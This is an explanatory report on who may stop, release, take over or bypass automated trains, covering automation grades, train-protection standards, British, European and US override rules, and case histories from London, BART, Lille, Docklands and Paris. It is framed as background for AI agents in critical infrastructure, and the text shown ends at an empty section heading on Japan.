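# Who can override an automated train, and what the railway record suggests for AI agents in critical infrastructure

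## How train control divides the work, and what override means

An automated train is one on which a machine does some or all of the driver's work. On London's Victoria line, the machine drives between stations while a member of staff sits in the cab and watches the track. On the Dubai Metro, it runs the whole service and needs no staff on board. Each railway must decide who may overrule the machine: who may stop the train, who may let it move again, who may take over the driving, and who may switch off the equipment that prevents collisions. Operators of power, water and transport systems face similar choices with AI agents, meaning general AI models that act through software tools over many steps with little human direction. Railways have been making these choices for more than half a century and have written many of them down.

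### Interlocking, protection, driving and supervision

A train cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed it often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. Railways therefore use equipment on the train and beside the track to keep trains apart. On a modern automated line, four systems share this work.

The interlocking is the oldest of these systems. It links the controls of signals and points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) so that nobody can set them in an unsafe combination. If a signaller requests a route that conflicts with one already in use, the interlocking blocks it. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), a review of rail cybersecurity, traces the device from mechanical and relay-based forms to electronic and computer-based ones.

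Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps each train within its speed limits and its movement authority, which *Railway applications* (2014), an urban train control standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines as permission to run up to a specific location. ATP compares the train's position and speed with these limits and applies the brakes if the train is about to break one. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, controlling its acceleration, coasting, braking and platform stops. Automatic train supervision (ATS) manages overall traffic by setting routes to match the timetable and holding trains back to even out the service. Controllers oversee all of this from a control room.

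ATP and ATO both work the brakes, but for different purposes. In IEC's example, commanding acceleration or braking to hold a train near a chosen speed is unrelated to safety, whereas commanding the emergency brake when the train exceeds its limit is safety-related. European main lines follow the same division. Their standard ATP is the European Train Control System (ETCS). *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from EUG, a group of railways that use ETCS, states that ATO "is not a safety critical system". ATO may drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing the safe movement of the train, and a failure in ATO must not affect the other safety systems.

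This division has practical advantages. ATO software is complicated and changes often because it has to account for the timetable, energy use, passenger comfort and the characteristics of each type of train. Protection has a much narrower function, which engineers can specify tightly and check thoroughly. It also works the same way whether a person or ATO is driving, so a railway can switch between them without having to prove again that trains will stay apart.

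The separation is incomplete. EUG specifies that ATO takes its basic train data from the onboard ETCS equipment, so a wrong entry there can give both systems wrong data. Both also depend on the same grip between wheel and rail for braking.

### Fail-safe design and integrity levels

Railways design protection equipment to be fail-safe, meaning that when it fails, it should fall into a condition that contains the hazard. In a traditional signalling circuit, a relay needs current to show that the line is clear, so a broken wire or a dead battery produces a stop signal. For a train, the safe state is usually standing still, though a train on fire in a tunnel may be better off continuing to the next station. Engineers then set a target for how rarely each safety function may fail dangerously, and standards sort these targets into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.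 IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), the current edition of the urban standard, bases the level on a risk analysis of each application, not on the line's degree of automation alone.

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) puts the tolerable hazard rate for the ETCS equipment on a train at 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running by a single unit. The rate covers failures to command the brakes when the information given to ETCS calls for braking, but not wrong information or brakes that respond too weakly.

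Athar and colleagues describe traditional fail-safe design as built for random, independent faults, and point out that an attacker can send plausible false data or cause several failures together. In their example from Poland in 2023, attackers reportedly stopped service by broadcasting radio-stop commands, which the old radio system could not authenticate. The trains responded as designed by halting, which is their safe state.

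### The grades of automation

Railways describe how much of the work a machine does with a scale of grades of automation (GoA), from GoA0 to GoA4. The grades come with a table of functions, which IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), a safety standard for driverless and unattended urban lines, sets out in full. Europe adopted the same text as EN 62267. In condensed form it looks like this:

| Function | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
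|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe separation of trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
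| Doors, the platform gap and safe starting | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service, watching their condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control room staff or both |

A widely available copy of the table, in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), wrongly lists acceleration and braking as a staff task at GoA2. The original table assigns them to the system, as does the pre-standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2005). The IEC standard of 2009 likewise defines semi-automated operation as one in which the machine accelerates and brakes, while a member of staff in the front cab watches the track and stops the train if there is a hazard. If the misprint were correct, GoA2 would be little more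 than manual driving under closer speed supervision.

The table shows that the machine takes over functions in a definite order. It takes over route and separation at GoA1, then speed and driving at GoA2. A system can perform these tasks from data about the railway, such as where the trains are and what speed the line allows. A person watches the track for a fallen tree or a trespasser until GoA3, and the person on board handles emergencies until GoA4. Even then, somebody may still have to talk to passengers and organise an evacuation, so the last cell of the table mentions the control room, which no other cell does.

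The grades describe who is responsible for a task, which can differ from what the equipment does. IEC notes that staff may remain responsible for a task that a technical system carries out. For example, the Office of Rail and Road places London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987 before the grades existed, nominally at GoA3, but notes that it is technically capable of running at GoA4. A GoA4 train can still carry staff with other duties, since EUG describes the grade as having no staff on board who are competent to operate the train.

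### A braking example

Stopping a train short of a fixed point is the task that railways have handed to machines most completely, and the arithmetic shows why. The distance a train needs is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 40 m before its brakes take full effect if they do so 2 seconds after the command. If it then slows by 1 m/s every second, it travels another 200 m, so it needs 240 m to stop. If the protected point is 500 m ahead, ATP can let the train run on for another 260 m before it has to command the brakes.

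Every term here is either a measurement or a stored number, so the equipment can do the calculation without recognising anything or guessing what anyone intends, and can repeat it several times a second, as ETCS does. According to the European Railway Agency, the full ETCS calculation allows for error in the speed measurement and for the possibility that the train is still accelerating while the emergency brake builds up. It also adjusts for slopes. On a downhill gradient of 1 in 100, gravity reduces the braking rate by about 0.1 m/s², and the train in the example would need about 262 m.

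When a person is driving, ETCS gives a series of warnings before it uses the emergency brake. It first indicates that braking is due, then shows the permitted speed falling, then sounds a warning if the train is going too fast. Some trains also apply the ordinary service brake automatically. ETCS will "bypass the human in charge", in the agency's words, only at the final limit. The agency likens older systems that react only once a train has passed a red signal to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

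Now suppose the rail is wet or icy and the train slows by only 0.5 m/s every second. The braking distance doubles to 400 m and the total becomes 440 m. If the ATP equipment still assumes 1 m/s², it will command the brakes 240 m before the limit. The train will pass the limit at about 14 m/s (51 km/h) and stop 200 m beyond it, even though every component has worked as designed and the equipment still meets its billion-hour target. Low grip contributed to a fatal collision of this general kind at Shady Grove, on the Washington Metro, in 1996.

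Engineers allow for this weakness by building in a margin. ETCS calculates from a guaranteed deceleration, which is lower than the one a train normally achieves. The European Railway Agency explains that on dry rail, engineers can work out statistically how often a train will brake worse than expected and choose the margin to suit. Wet rail remains "extremely difficult to model", so they rely on field tests under a reference level of reduced grip. Transport for London's *Emergency Braking Curve* for the Underground's S Stock trains has the same limitation. It applies to level track and dry rail, with a note that gradients and damp will change the result.

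A railway could always assume the worst, but in the example every train would then need 440 m instead of 240 m, and fewer trains would fit on the line. EUG takes a more flexible approach for the driving system. Trackside equipment sends ATO the expected level of grip, and a train that detects a change reports it so that the trains behind can adjust. The first train to meet the change has no such report to use.

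### Four powers, and who holds them

A person or a machine overrides an automated train by displacing what its automation would otherwise do. The word "override" covers at least four different powers. The EUG requirements are a good guide to these powers because they specify who does what at each grade of automation (GoA), although the member railways have so far agreed only the requirements for GoA1 and GoA2 and include the rest for information.

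The power to stop a train is the most widely shared, and in general one party can use it alone. At GoA2 the driver can apply the brakes at any time, which disengages ATO. A safety system that applies the brakes has the same effect. The control room can hold a train at a station. On a driverless or unattended train, a passenger who pulls the alarm just after departure stops the train at once if it can still stop within the platform area. Away from a station, the Office of Rail and Road wants controllers to direct the train to a suitable stopping place instead, because a halt between stations can leave passengers far from help.

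Releasing a train, by contrast, requires clearance from several parties. Before an ATO train may depart, EUG requires that no safety system is holding the brakes on, that the control side is not holding the train, that the doors are closed and locked, and that the train has a valid journey to follow, among other conditions. Once these are met, the grade of automation determines how the train starts. At GoA2 the driver gives the command. At GoA3 it can come from the attendant or the trackside system, and at GoA4 the train starts by itself. After a fire or smoke alarm, however, a GoA3 or GoA4 train may resume automatic running only when authorised staff give a safety command.

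While ATO is controlling the train, the driver can override it by moving the combined traction and brake lever towards braking. If the driver moves the lever towards traction, the command has no effect and ATO sounds a warning.

The power to change mode determines who drives next. The driver can choose another available grade while the train is moving, and the trackside system can order a move to a lower one. The danger is that neither side drives because each is relying on the other. EUG therefore requires the person taking over a moving train to acknowledge the change before it happens. If no acknowledgement comes within a set time, ATO brakes the train until it does or until the train has stopped. At GoA3 and GoA4, where there may be nobody in a position to take over, the train must stop as soon as automatic driving is about to disengage. Protection stays in place when the mode changes.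 If ATO fails at GoA2, the driver can continue manually, but ETCS still enforces the limits.

The power to bypass is the most dangerous of the four, because it removes those limits by disabling or ignoring the protection function itself. EUG gives ATO a lesser freedom, letting it disregard the permitted-speed, warning and service-brake curves when approaching a speed reduction or a stop. Those curves mainly give a human driver time to react, and the emergency limit still applies. Railways need some power to bypass because protection equipment sometimes fails, and a stopped train blocks everything behind it. Typically a member of staff isolates the faulty equipment under a written procedure, and the train proceeds slowly enough for the driver to stop short of anything visible ahead. The driver, rather than the machine, must now judge what speed is safe. On the figures used above, and counting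 the 2 seconds as the driver's reaction and the brake delay together, a driver who can see 100 m should stay below about 12 m/s (44 km/h) on good rail and 9 m/s (33 km/h) on poor rail.

This is why "who has override?" has no single answer, even for one train at one moment. If a GoA2 train is standing at a platform with its emergency brakes on, the driver can keep it there but cannot start it, because the protection system must first release the brakes and the control room may also be holding the train. Switching to manual driving removes neither obstacle. Isolating the protection equipment might get the train moving, but whether the driver may do that alone or only with the control room's permission depends on the railway's rules.

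## What standards and regulators assign to staff, control rooms and protection systems

Railway standards and regulations record how people divided these powers when they had time to think. They are good evidence of what those people intended, but much weaker evidence of what happens on the line. For example, a rule can require a controller to find out why a train stopped, but it can't show how thoroughly controllers do so when other trains are queuing behind.

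The international safety standard IEC 62267 contains the grades table, and a second international standard, IEC 62290, covers the systems that manage and control urban trains. Neither is law on its own. British law requires a risk assessment, and the Office of Rail and Road, the rail safety regulator, expects that assessment to go through the table and consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs each function. The table does not specify who may overrule whom, but the regulator's July 2024 principles for unattended passenger trains cover much of this.

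The principles set goals and leave the engineering to each railway. When the Office of Rail and Road consulted on them in 2022, Britain's unattended trains were mainly the airport shuttles at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted, so the regulator had little British experience to draw on. Some of its choices were contested, and several changed between the January 2022 draft and the final version.

### Stopping

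An unattended train must brake by itself if it derails, detects an obstacle in its path or has a door opened without authority. After a derailment or a forced door, either controllers or the system must also be able to stop other trains approaching the spot. A forced door also cuts off the electrical supply, presumably because whoever opened it may be about to climb down onto the track.

The derailment rule applies everywhere, including in depots. The obstacle rule applies only where detection is necessary for safety, and then only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator also wants the detection range to grow with the train's speed, which is demanding. On the braking figures used earlier, a train needs 70 m to stop from 10 metres per second and 240 m from 20 metres per second. A sensor on the faster train would have to pick out a dangerous object at that distance, perhaps around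 a bend.

Reviewers at RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, doubted that such equipment existed, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*. The on-board devices they knew of braked only after the train had hit something. Trackside detectors could give earlier warning but often raised false alarms, for instance when a pigeon set them off. The reviewers suggested adding a "reasonably practicable" qualification, and the final principles include one.

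The train reports other safety-critical faults to the control room, where controllers decide whether to stop it at once or take it out of service at the next opportunity.

### The passenger alarm

When a passenger sets off an alarm, the railway knows very little about the cause, which could be a fire, a fight, a heart attack or a mistake. The Office of Rail and Road therefore makes the response depend on where the train is.

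If the train is standing at a platform, the alarm holds it there until controllers reset the alarm. If the train is leaving and any part of it is still at the platform, it stops, even if it comes to rest outside the station. This rule is broader than EUG's. Outside a station, the train keeps moving. The alarm alerts the controllers and shows them the relevant camera pictures, and they direct the train to the next suitable point or station, where staff and emergency services can reach it.

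A halt between stations can put passengers in more danger than whatever caused the alarm. If the train is on fire in a tunnel, smoke collects around it, rescuers have to come in on foot and passengers have to walk out. RSSB's reviewers also feared that people on a stopped train with no staff would panic and get off by themselves. Under the regulator's door rule, forcing even one door would cut the electrical supply and cause controllers to stop approaching trains, so one badly placed halt could strand several trains between stations.

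Under the Office of Rail and Road's draft, the train would have stopped automatically at the next station, and controllers could not have chosen another place. RSSB favoured that certainty and wanted every unattended railway to plan on trains "always being brought to a stop at the nearest station" in any emergency. The final version lets controllers choose where to stop the train, which is better if the next station is on fire or there is a good access point before it. However, the controller must notice the alarm, make sense of the pictures and decide before the train has gone too far, and the rule sets no default if the controller does not respond.

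On main-line trains, the driver can overrule a passenger alarm only while the alarm system is working and the driver is responding. The main-line standard for passenger alarms allows the driver to keep the train moving to a safe location, but the train stops automatically if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. If the alarm system has failed or staff have isolated it, a passenger who uses the alarm applies the brakes directly, according to the European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers.

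The European Union's operating rules give main-line drivers similar discretion over where to stop. Under the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), a driver who learns of a danger to the train must stop "as soon as it is safe to do so". The driver's display can mark non-stopping areas, where the driver should avoid stopping, and safe areas, which are suitable for stopping.

### Releasing a stopped train

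After obstacle detection stops an unattended train, only an authorised person competent to make the decision should let it continue. That person must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that the train can safely continue. The Office of Rail and Road requires much the same record when doors will not close after a set number of attempts, when somebody has forced a door open, and before a train passes a known fire on or beside the line. Writing down a cause obliges the person to have an explanation and gives investigators something to check if that explanation proves wrong.

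An ordinary stop, such as one at a red signal, needs no such decision. The train may restart by itself once the signalling gives it authority and its control system confirms the train is in a safe condition. If this confirmation does not come within a set time, the railway must treat the train as failed and start recovering it. ASLEF, the train drivers' union, had pointed out that the draft did not cover this case.

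ASLEF also asked where the authorised person would be. It argued that cameras have faults and blind spots, and that someone should physically inspect whatever had set off a platform's detection system. The final version requires authority and competence but does not require the person to be on site. It also dropped the draft's requirement that an authorised person act on board before a train could restart after a door was forced, so a control room can release a train that no railway staff have visited.

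Remote release can avoid a long wait between stations when the nearest member of staff is some distance away, and such waits tempt passengers to climb out. However, a camera may not show a person under the train. The final version also requires less certainty about the cause of an obstacle alarm. Under the draft, the person making the release had to record that the source was "known and resolved", whereas the final version accepts a suspected cause. RSSB had commented about doors that a quick look does not always reveal why something failed. The change is realistic, but it means a controller may make a release based on a best guess from a screen.

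### A bypass that nobody holds

The principles allow no bypass for doors. If something obstructs a train door or platform door and the system cannot prove the door closed and locked, the train must not be able to move "either automatically or by human intervention". The obstructed doors reopen. After a set number of failed attempts to close, they stay open until an authorised person resets them, and the train still cannot start until the doors have completed the reset procedure.

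The regulator can be strict here because a train at a platform with its doors open is in about the safest place it could be, and its passengers can walk off. The rule can cause delays, because a faulty sensor may hold the train just as a trapped coat would, even if a controller can see on camera that the doorway is clear. The same rule could trap people if it applied without exception to a train stalled in a tunnel, so the principles provide other ways to move that train.

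### Changing mode, and people on the track

If an unattended train loses power or its control system fails, the railway must follow a plan prepared in advance. Either the train switches to a restricted "limp home" configuration, or the railway makes the track safe so that staff can reach the train.

Once the passengers are off, the Office of Rail and Road allows three methods of recovery. An operator on board can drive from a console with a view of the track, or an operator in the control room can drive remotely with a clear view ahead. Both methods have a speed limit. The third method is for another train to assist, with its driver getting information about the path ahead from a camera or from an assistant at the front of the failed train. In all three, the person controlling the train is authorised to drive and has some means of knowing what lies ahead. RSSB noted that staff who rarely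 drive by sight would need to maintain that skill and their knowledge of the route.

Unattended running must also stop if the railway knows, or has good reason to suspect, that someone is on the track. Staff may not routinely work near unattended trains, and when safety requires it, automatic movement must normally stop. The regulator does not rely on obstacle detection to protect people the railway already knows about.

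Drivers also inspect a line by looking at it every day. To replace some of that inspection, the railway must run a sweep train along the whole line if unattended service has stopped for more than 24 hours. The sweep train may be automatic if it carries no passengers and runs slowly enough for its sensors to stop it short of an obstacle. The Office of Rail and Road's draft had required a sweep whenever service was not continuous around the clock, and so after every ordinary night closure. The final version still requires an empty train after maintenance, on whatever part of the line was out of use. After an accident, once a competent person has declared the line fit, the first automatic train may run through in a restricted mode and no longer has to be empty, as the draft had required.

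### "At least as good"

Under the general test for an unattended railway, the automated equipment as a whole must produce results "at least as good" as those of a railway run by human drivers and controllers. The test is attractive because it does not demand perfection and can apply to technology that nobody has invented yet.

It is also ambiguous, because the Office of Rail and Road applies it in one place to the system as a whole and in another to the functions that machines take over from people. These two versions can produce opposite results. Suppose that a line with drivers has eight serious injuries a year, six at the platform edge and two from objects on the track. After automation, it has three at the platform edge and four from objects. The railway passes as a whole because total injuries have fallen from eight to seven, but it fails when each function is judged separately because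 it has become worse at avoiding objects.

The regulator also does not specify whether the comparison should be with typical drivers, the best drivers or the drivers who work on that line today. A railway that automates often installs new trains and platform doors at the same time, and would probably improve on its old record even if the automation contributed nothing. The principles do not specify what to count, over how many years, or how sure the railway has to be.

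Some of what drivers do is hard to measure. The regulator's examples are noticing track defects and severe weather, and responding to how passengers behave. Evacuation plans have to be at least as effective as having staff on board, which a railway can rehearse but can hardly prove without an emergency. Comparing automation with human drivers can also support the case for automation, as when RSSB objected that a human driver could not meet the draft's obstacle rule.

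### Permitted bypass on European main lines

Main-line rules do permit bypass, and concentrate on who may authorise it and what limits remain afterwards.

Under ETCS, a train must normally stop before its end of authority, the point where its permission to run ends. If a fault prevents the system from extending that permission, the signaller can authorise the driver to pass the point. According to EUR-Lex, the signaller must first check the conditions for the route and any speed restrictions, then issue a standard order called a European Instruction. The driver checks the applicable speed limit and selects the override function.

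The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* describes an override function that suppresses the emergency stop ETCS would otherwise impose at the end of authority (EOA). The function also imposes its own speed limit. It ends automatically after a set time or distance, and also ends when the train has passed the EOA.

The train then usually runs in "staff responsible" mode. According to the European Railway Agency's *Staff responsible (SR)*, the driver must check that the track is free and the points are correctly set, and must drive on sight unless the signaller has established that the way is clear. ETCS still enforces a maximum speed and distance, and it stops a train that exceeds the distance. Override therefore replaces a precise limit with cruder ones. The driver can change both limits while the train is standing still, and is responsible for entering reasonable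 values.

Procedure requires the signaller's consent, but ETCS does not check for it. The override button becomes available when the train is slow enough, is in a suitable mode and has valid data. ETCS would therefore accept an override from a driver who misheard a message or acted on one meant for another train, although the speed limit that still applies would reduce the damage.

If a train passes the end of its authority without permission, ETCS trips it, applying the emergency brakes until it stops. The driver cannot cancel them. To go forward again, the driver needs a different instruction from the signaller, who must check the route again. In an emergency, the driver may move the train backwards straight away and report to the signaller afterwards, since people could die while the driver waits for permission.

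Isolation goes further than override, because it physically disconnects the ETCS equipment from the brakes or from other equipment on the train. According to the European Railway Agency's *Isolation (IS)*, the driver can always do this, but putting the equipment back into service requires a special procedure to prove that it is safe. Somebody on the train has to be able to isolate the equipment because a fault can hold the brakes on. The procedure for restoring it is stricter because equipment that has failed once may fail again if staff simply reconnect it. The operating rules provide a check on the driver, who must report to the signaller after any on-board failure that affects the running of the train and may not start or resume the journey without permission.

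Selecting the ETCS override disengages ATO, and none of the modes that can follow is automatic, so a person must take over the driving before ETCS relaxes its limit. Niels Brandenburger, a human factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, gives a reason for this kind of division between people and machines in the European Railway Agency's *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*. He expects machines to outperform people at routine driving under full protection, but thinks human judgement and communication will remain vital where that protection is unavailable.

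Brandenburger also argues that whoever performs an action should, wherever possible, carry the legal responsibility for it. ETCS override seems to fit this principle only in part. The handbook makes the driver "fully responsible for the train driving", but the driver relies on the signaller's check of a route that is mostly out of sight. An unattended train has no driver to share the responsibility, and under the British principles it passes to the authorised person, who may be releasing the train from a desk.

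### Running without positive train control in the United States

American main lines use positive train control (PTC) for much the same purpose as ATP. It must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set points. The federal definition of "cut out", as CustomsMobile reproduces it, covers both a system that disables itself and one that a person disables with authorisation.

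A train that loses PTC after leaving its first terminal may continue, but eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* sets a maximum speed that depends on what other protection is left. Block signals show the driver whether the next section of line is occupied. Cab signals display similar information inside the cab, and automatic train control can apply the brakes.

| Protection still in use | Passenger trains | Ordinary freight | Freight that is toxic if inhaled |
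|---|---|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| Block signals | 59 mph (95 km/h) | 49 mph (79 km/h) | 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | 79 mph (127 km/h) | 79 mph (127 km/h) | 79 mph (127 km/h) |

The crew must report the failure as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the onboard equipment failed, the train may go no farther than the next designated place for repair or exchange. On lines where PTC is the only means of giving crews their mandatory instructions, the train must keep to restricted speed, slow enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see, until the railroad has cleared all other traffic from the stretch ahead.

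If the same fault appears before departure, the train generally may not leave. A train at its terminal is easier to repair or replace, and nobody is stranded on the line. Similarly, under European rules, a train with a failed on-board radio may not start a service on a line that requires a radio, but it may continue under certain conditions if the radio fails during the journey.

Keeping trains in the terminal also disrupts service. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) counted about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains on which PTC failed to start up in 2023. Railroads also voluntarily reported eight wider outages, each affecting several trains. An exception that had let such trains run expired at the end of 2022. The agency proposed a narrower exception for the wider outages, which would let trains run for 24 hours at speeds like those in the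 table and then only at restricted speed. These limits were meant partly to make railroads repair faults quickly. The railroads strongly supported the agency's aims. Unions also wanted to keep trains running, but worried that more flexibility could delay repairs or make the railway less safe. As of July 2026, the federal rule on PTC failures did not include the proposal.

When PTC fails across a whole railway, the decision to keep running can go to the regulator. On 5 December 2025, two Florida railways lost the servers that supported their PTC systems. That day, they sought and received permission to keep running with restrictions, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate*. Planned outages allow more scrutiny. When a Chicago-area railway asked in February 2026 to switch off PTC twice for network maintenance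 and new firewall hardware, the agency published the request and invited public comment.

In April 2026 the agency issued a rule clarifying that it can dismiss violations that do not represent a "practical safety issue". Its lawyers will decide case by case what that means, although two unions had asked for a definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rail Regulator Sides With Industry on Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026). The speed table sets out what a crew should do after losing PTC, and the 2023 figures count trains on which PTC never started, but neither shows how often crews kept to the speed limits.

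## How operating railways decided whether to keep staff on board

Railways in London, San Francisco and Lille decided whether to keep staff on their automated trains long before the IEC published its table of automation grades. Later railways had more experience to draw on, but still made different choices with similar equipment. Tunnels, wages, union agreements and passengers' anxiety all affected the decision.

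### London keeps the driver and drops the guard

London Transport tested automatic driving on part of the Central line from 1964 and opened the Victoria line with it in September 1968. One running rail carried continuous safety information to the train, and if the train lost that signal, its brakes came on. The other carried commands, such as speeds and instructions to stop. This was an early version of the split between automatic train protection (ATP) and automatic train operation (ATO).

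When the Victoria line opened, Underground trains normally had a driver at the front and a guard at the back who worked the doors. On the new line, London Transport moved the door controls to the front cab and did without the guard. The driver, renamed the train operator, closed the doors and pressed two buttons at once to start the train, which then drove itself to the next station. If it stopped at a signal on the way, it restarted by itself when the line cleared, so the operator controlled starts only at platforms.

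After the driving was automated, the operator could still watch the track, drive if the equipment failed, and help passengers get out. London's deep tunnels are mostly too narrow for anyone to walk beside a train, so passengers have to leave through the end of the train and follow the track to a station. Somebody has to make sure the current is off and lead them. In 2024 the Mayor of London confirmed that there were no plans for driverless Underground trains, although the programme for new trains had allowed for them.

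### BART and the regulator

In the 1950s, consultants to the planners of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) originally imagined an "attendant" who would look after passengers like an airline stewardess and have no part in driving, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a report for the US Congress.

By the time BART opened in September 1972, the attendant had become an operator, one for each train of up to ten cars. The equipment drove the train, stopped it at stations and worked the doors. The operator could always apply the emergency brake, hold the train at a station, keep the doors open or select a slower running mode. Taking over the driving was much less practical, because the train had to stop first. *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART* (Hickman, 1994) found that manual running during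 faults was limited to less than 25 mph (40 km/h), on a railway built for 80 mph (129 km/h). An operator who took over would delay every train behind.

Philadelphia's Lindenwold line, which opened in early 1969, gave its operators more to do. They worked the doors and started the train, and they could drive it manually at full speed. Each operator had to drive one trip a day by hand to stay in practice. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this skill was also useful on slippery rails, where the operators did better than the automatic equipment.

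On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a crystal oscillator on one of its trains ran at the wrong frequency and produced a speed command that was too high. The train overran Fremont station, at the end of the line, and hit a sandpile meant for overruns (Friedlander, 1975, *Fixing BART*). Nobody died and the injuries were minor. A hazard analysis the year before had identified excessive speed commands as a possible failure, but according to Hickman, the main contractor had not investigated further.

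Keeping an operator on board did not prevent the accident, and the cab's design helps explain why the operator was a weak safeguard. The console originally showed the train's actual speed but not the speed the equipment was commanding. BART later added the commanded speed, which would help an operator notice when a train was not following its command. But at Fremont the train was following a wrong command, so the two speeds would probably have matched. The operator would have needed to know that the speed was wrong for that stretch of track and to brake early enough.

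California's Public Utilities Commission had been responsible for BART's safety since 1957, but it had little experience with transit and did little to oversee the contractor's design of the system. After the overrun, the commission, the National Transportation Safety Board and two arms of the state legislature investigated. They found that the track equipment did not always detect trains, which was a more serious problem than the oscillator because the protection system could treat an occupied section of track as clear.

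The regulator responded by relying on more people and then on another layer of equipment. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (1974), BART had opened its first lines with an operator on each train and supervisors at key stations as a manual override. During 1973 the commission authorised three more lines to run under manual block working, in which staff confirm that the train ahead has moved on before they let the next one leave. That October BART began testing computers to enforce a two-station gap between trains. The computers checked that the sequence of train detections made sense before clearing a train to move.

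Removing these precautions took much longer than adding them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Seventh Interim Opinion* (1977) dealt with a staff list of 67 safety items that still needed correction. In December 1977 BART asked to run without the computer-enforced separation. The California Public Utilities Commission (1980) decided the application in June 1980, nearly eight years after the overrun.

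BART's formal arrangement stayed much the same throughout, with an automatic train and one operator in the cab, but the power to release a train shifted from the original protection system to station staff and then partly to a second set of computers. The operator's own powers had little to do with this shift.

### Lille takes everyone off

In 1976 no urban metro ran without staff on its trains. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many in the industry thought such a metro was not viable, because passengers would need an employee to take charge in an emergency. There was some evidence for this at Dallas-Fort Worth Airport, where small unattended vehicles carried passengers between terminals. When a vehicle stopped between stations, people became anxious even if nothing was wrong. Some got out and walked along the track, which shut down the system until staff could collect them.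 The airport also had to hire extra station employees to give passengers information.

Lille opened an unattended metro in 1983, two years after a smaller driverless line in Kobe, Japan. Its trains had only two short cars but could run about a minute apart, which would have been hard to afford with drivers. If a round trip takes an hour, running a train every three minutes requires 20 trains and 20 drivers at any time. Trains one-third as long would have to run every minute to carry the same number of passengers, which would require 60 drivers. Without drivers to pay, a city can build shorter stations and run frequent trains even in the evening.

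To run trains without drivers, Lille had to replace what a driver sees and does. At stations, glass walls with sliding doors separate the platform from the track, and the doors open only when a train is standing behind them. The rest of the line runs in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. These barriers make it much less likely that anyone will get onto the track, though they do not detect a person who does. In 1983, keeping people off the track was a far easier engineering problem than building a machine to recognise them.

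Passengers can talk to the control room through intercoms, and controllers can see stations on camera. Roving staff travel around the line, check tickets, help passengers and go to trains that have broken down. They can drive these trains from a console that is normally locked. Controllers can stop trains and release them after an incident, while any qualified person who reaches a train can drive it manually.

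Controllers and roving staff are least able to replace a driver when several things go wrong together. A driver attends to one train, but after a power failure a controller may have intercom calls from several at once. Roving staff also have to reach a stalled train before they can help, perhaps on foot through a tunnel. Lille accepted a slower response on the train in exchange for a line where fewer people would end up on the track.

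### Docklands keeps an attendant

London's Docklands Light Railway opened four years after Lille and made nearly the opposite choice. Its trains ran automatically from the start and had no driver's cab, but each carried an attendant. The railway ran mostly on viaducts and old railway land. Its stations were simple, with no platform doors, and most had no staff.

The attendant checks the platform edge and closes the doors before the train can leave. Between stations, the attendant can walk through the train, inspect tickets and answer questions. If the automatic system fails, the attendant unlocks a console at the front and drives. One person therefore replaces the platform doors, ticket inspectors and recovery staff used in Lille, and is already on the train when something goes wrong.

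The equipment could run trains without an attendant (GoA4), but the railway's door procedure and fault response depend on one. To remove attendants, the railway would need other ways to check the platform edge and reach stranded passengers.

The arrangement also avoids much of the boredom of sitting in a cab watching a machine drive, because the attendant has other work. The drawback is that nobody watches the track for most of the journey.

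### Paris converts a line that already had drivers

Unlike Lille and Docklands, which were new railways, Paris Line 1 had opened in 1900 and was among the busiest lines in the city when its operator, RATP, decided to run it unattended. Its trains had driven themselves between stations since 1972, with a driver in the cab to work the doors, start the train and take over when necessary. RATP had also run Line 14 without drivers since opening it in 1998.

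Staff fitted platform doors at every station, mostly at night, so that the line could stay open during the day. The first unattended trains entered service in November 2011. They shared the track with driver-operated trains for about a year, until the last of those left service at the end of 2012. RATP agreed with its unions that nobody would lose their job. Many drivers moved to other lines, and some took supervisory posts on the converted line.

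Running trains with and without drivers on the same line complicated the division of powers. The same controllers had to talk to drivers on some trains and send commands to others, and the platform doors had to work with both. But mixed running let RATP add unattended trains gradually and keep trained drivers on the line while it found the faults.

The line went directly from GoA2 to GoA4. Stopping at GoA3, with an attendant on each train, would have meant paying for the platform doors and new control equipment while RATP still had to find staff for every extra train. With nobody needed on board, controllers can add trains when a concert ends or a crowd builds up, without calling in drivers.

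### Japan's grade between two and three

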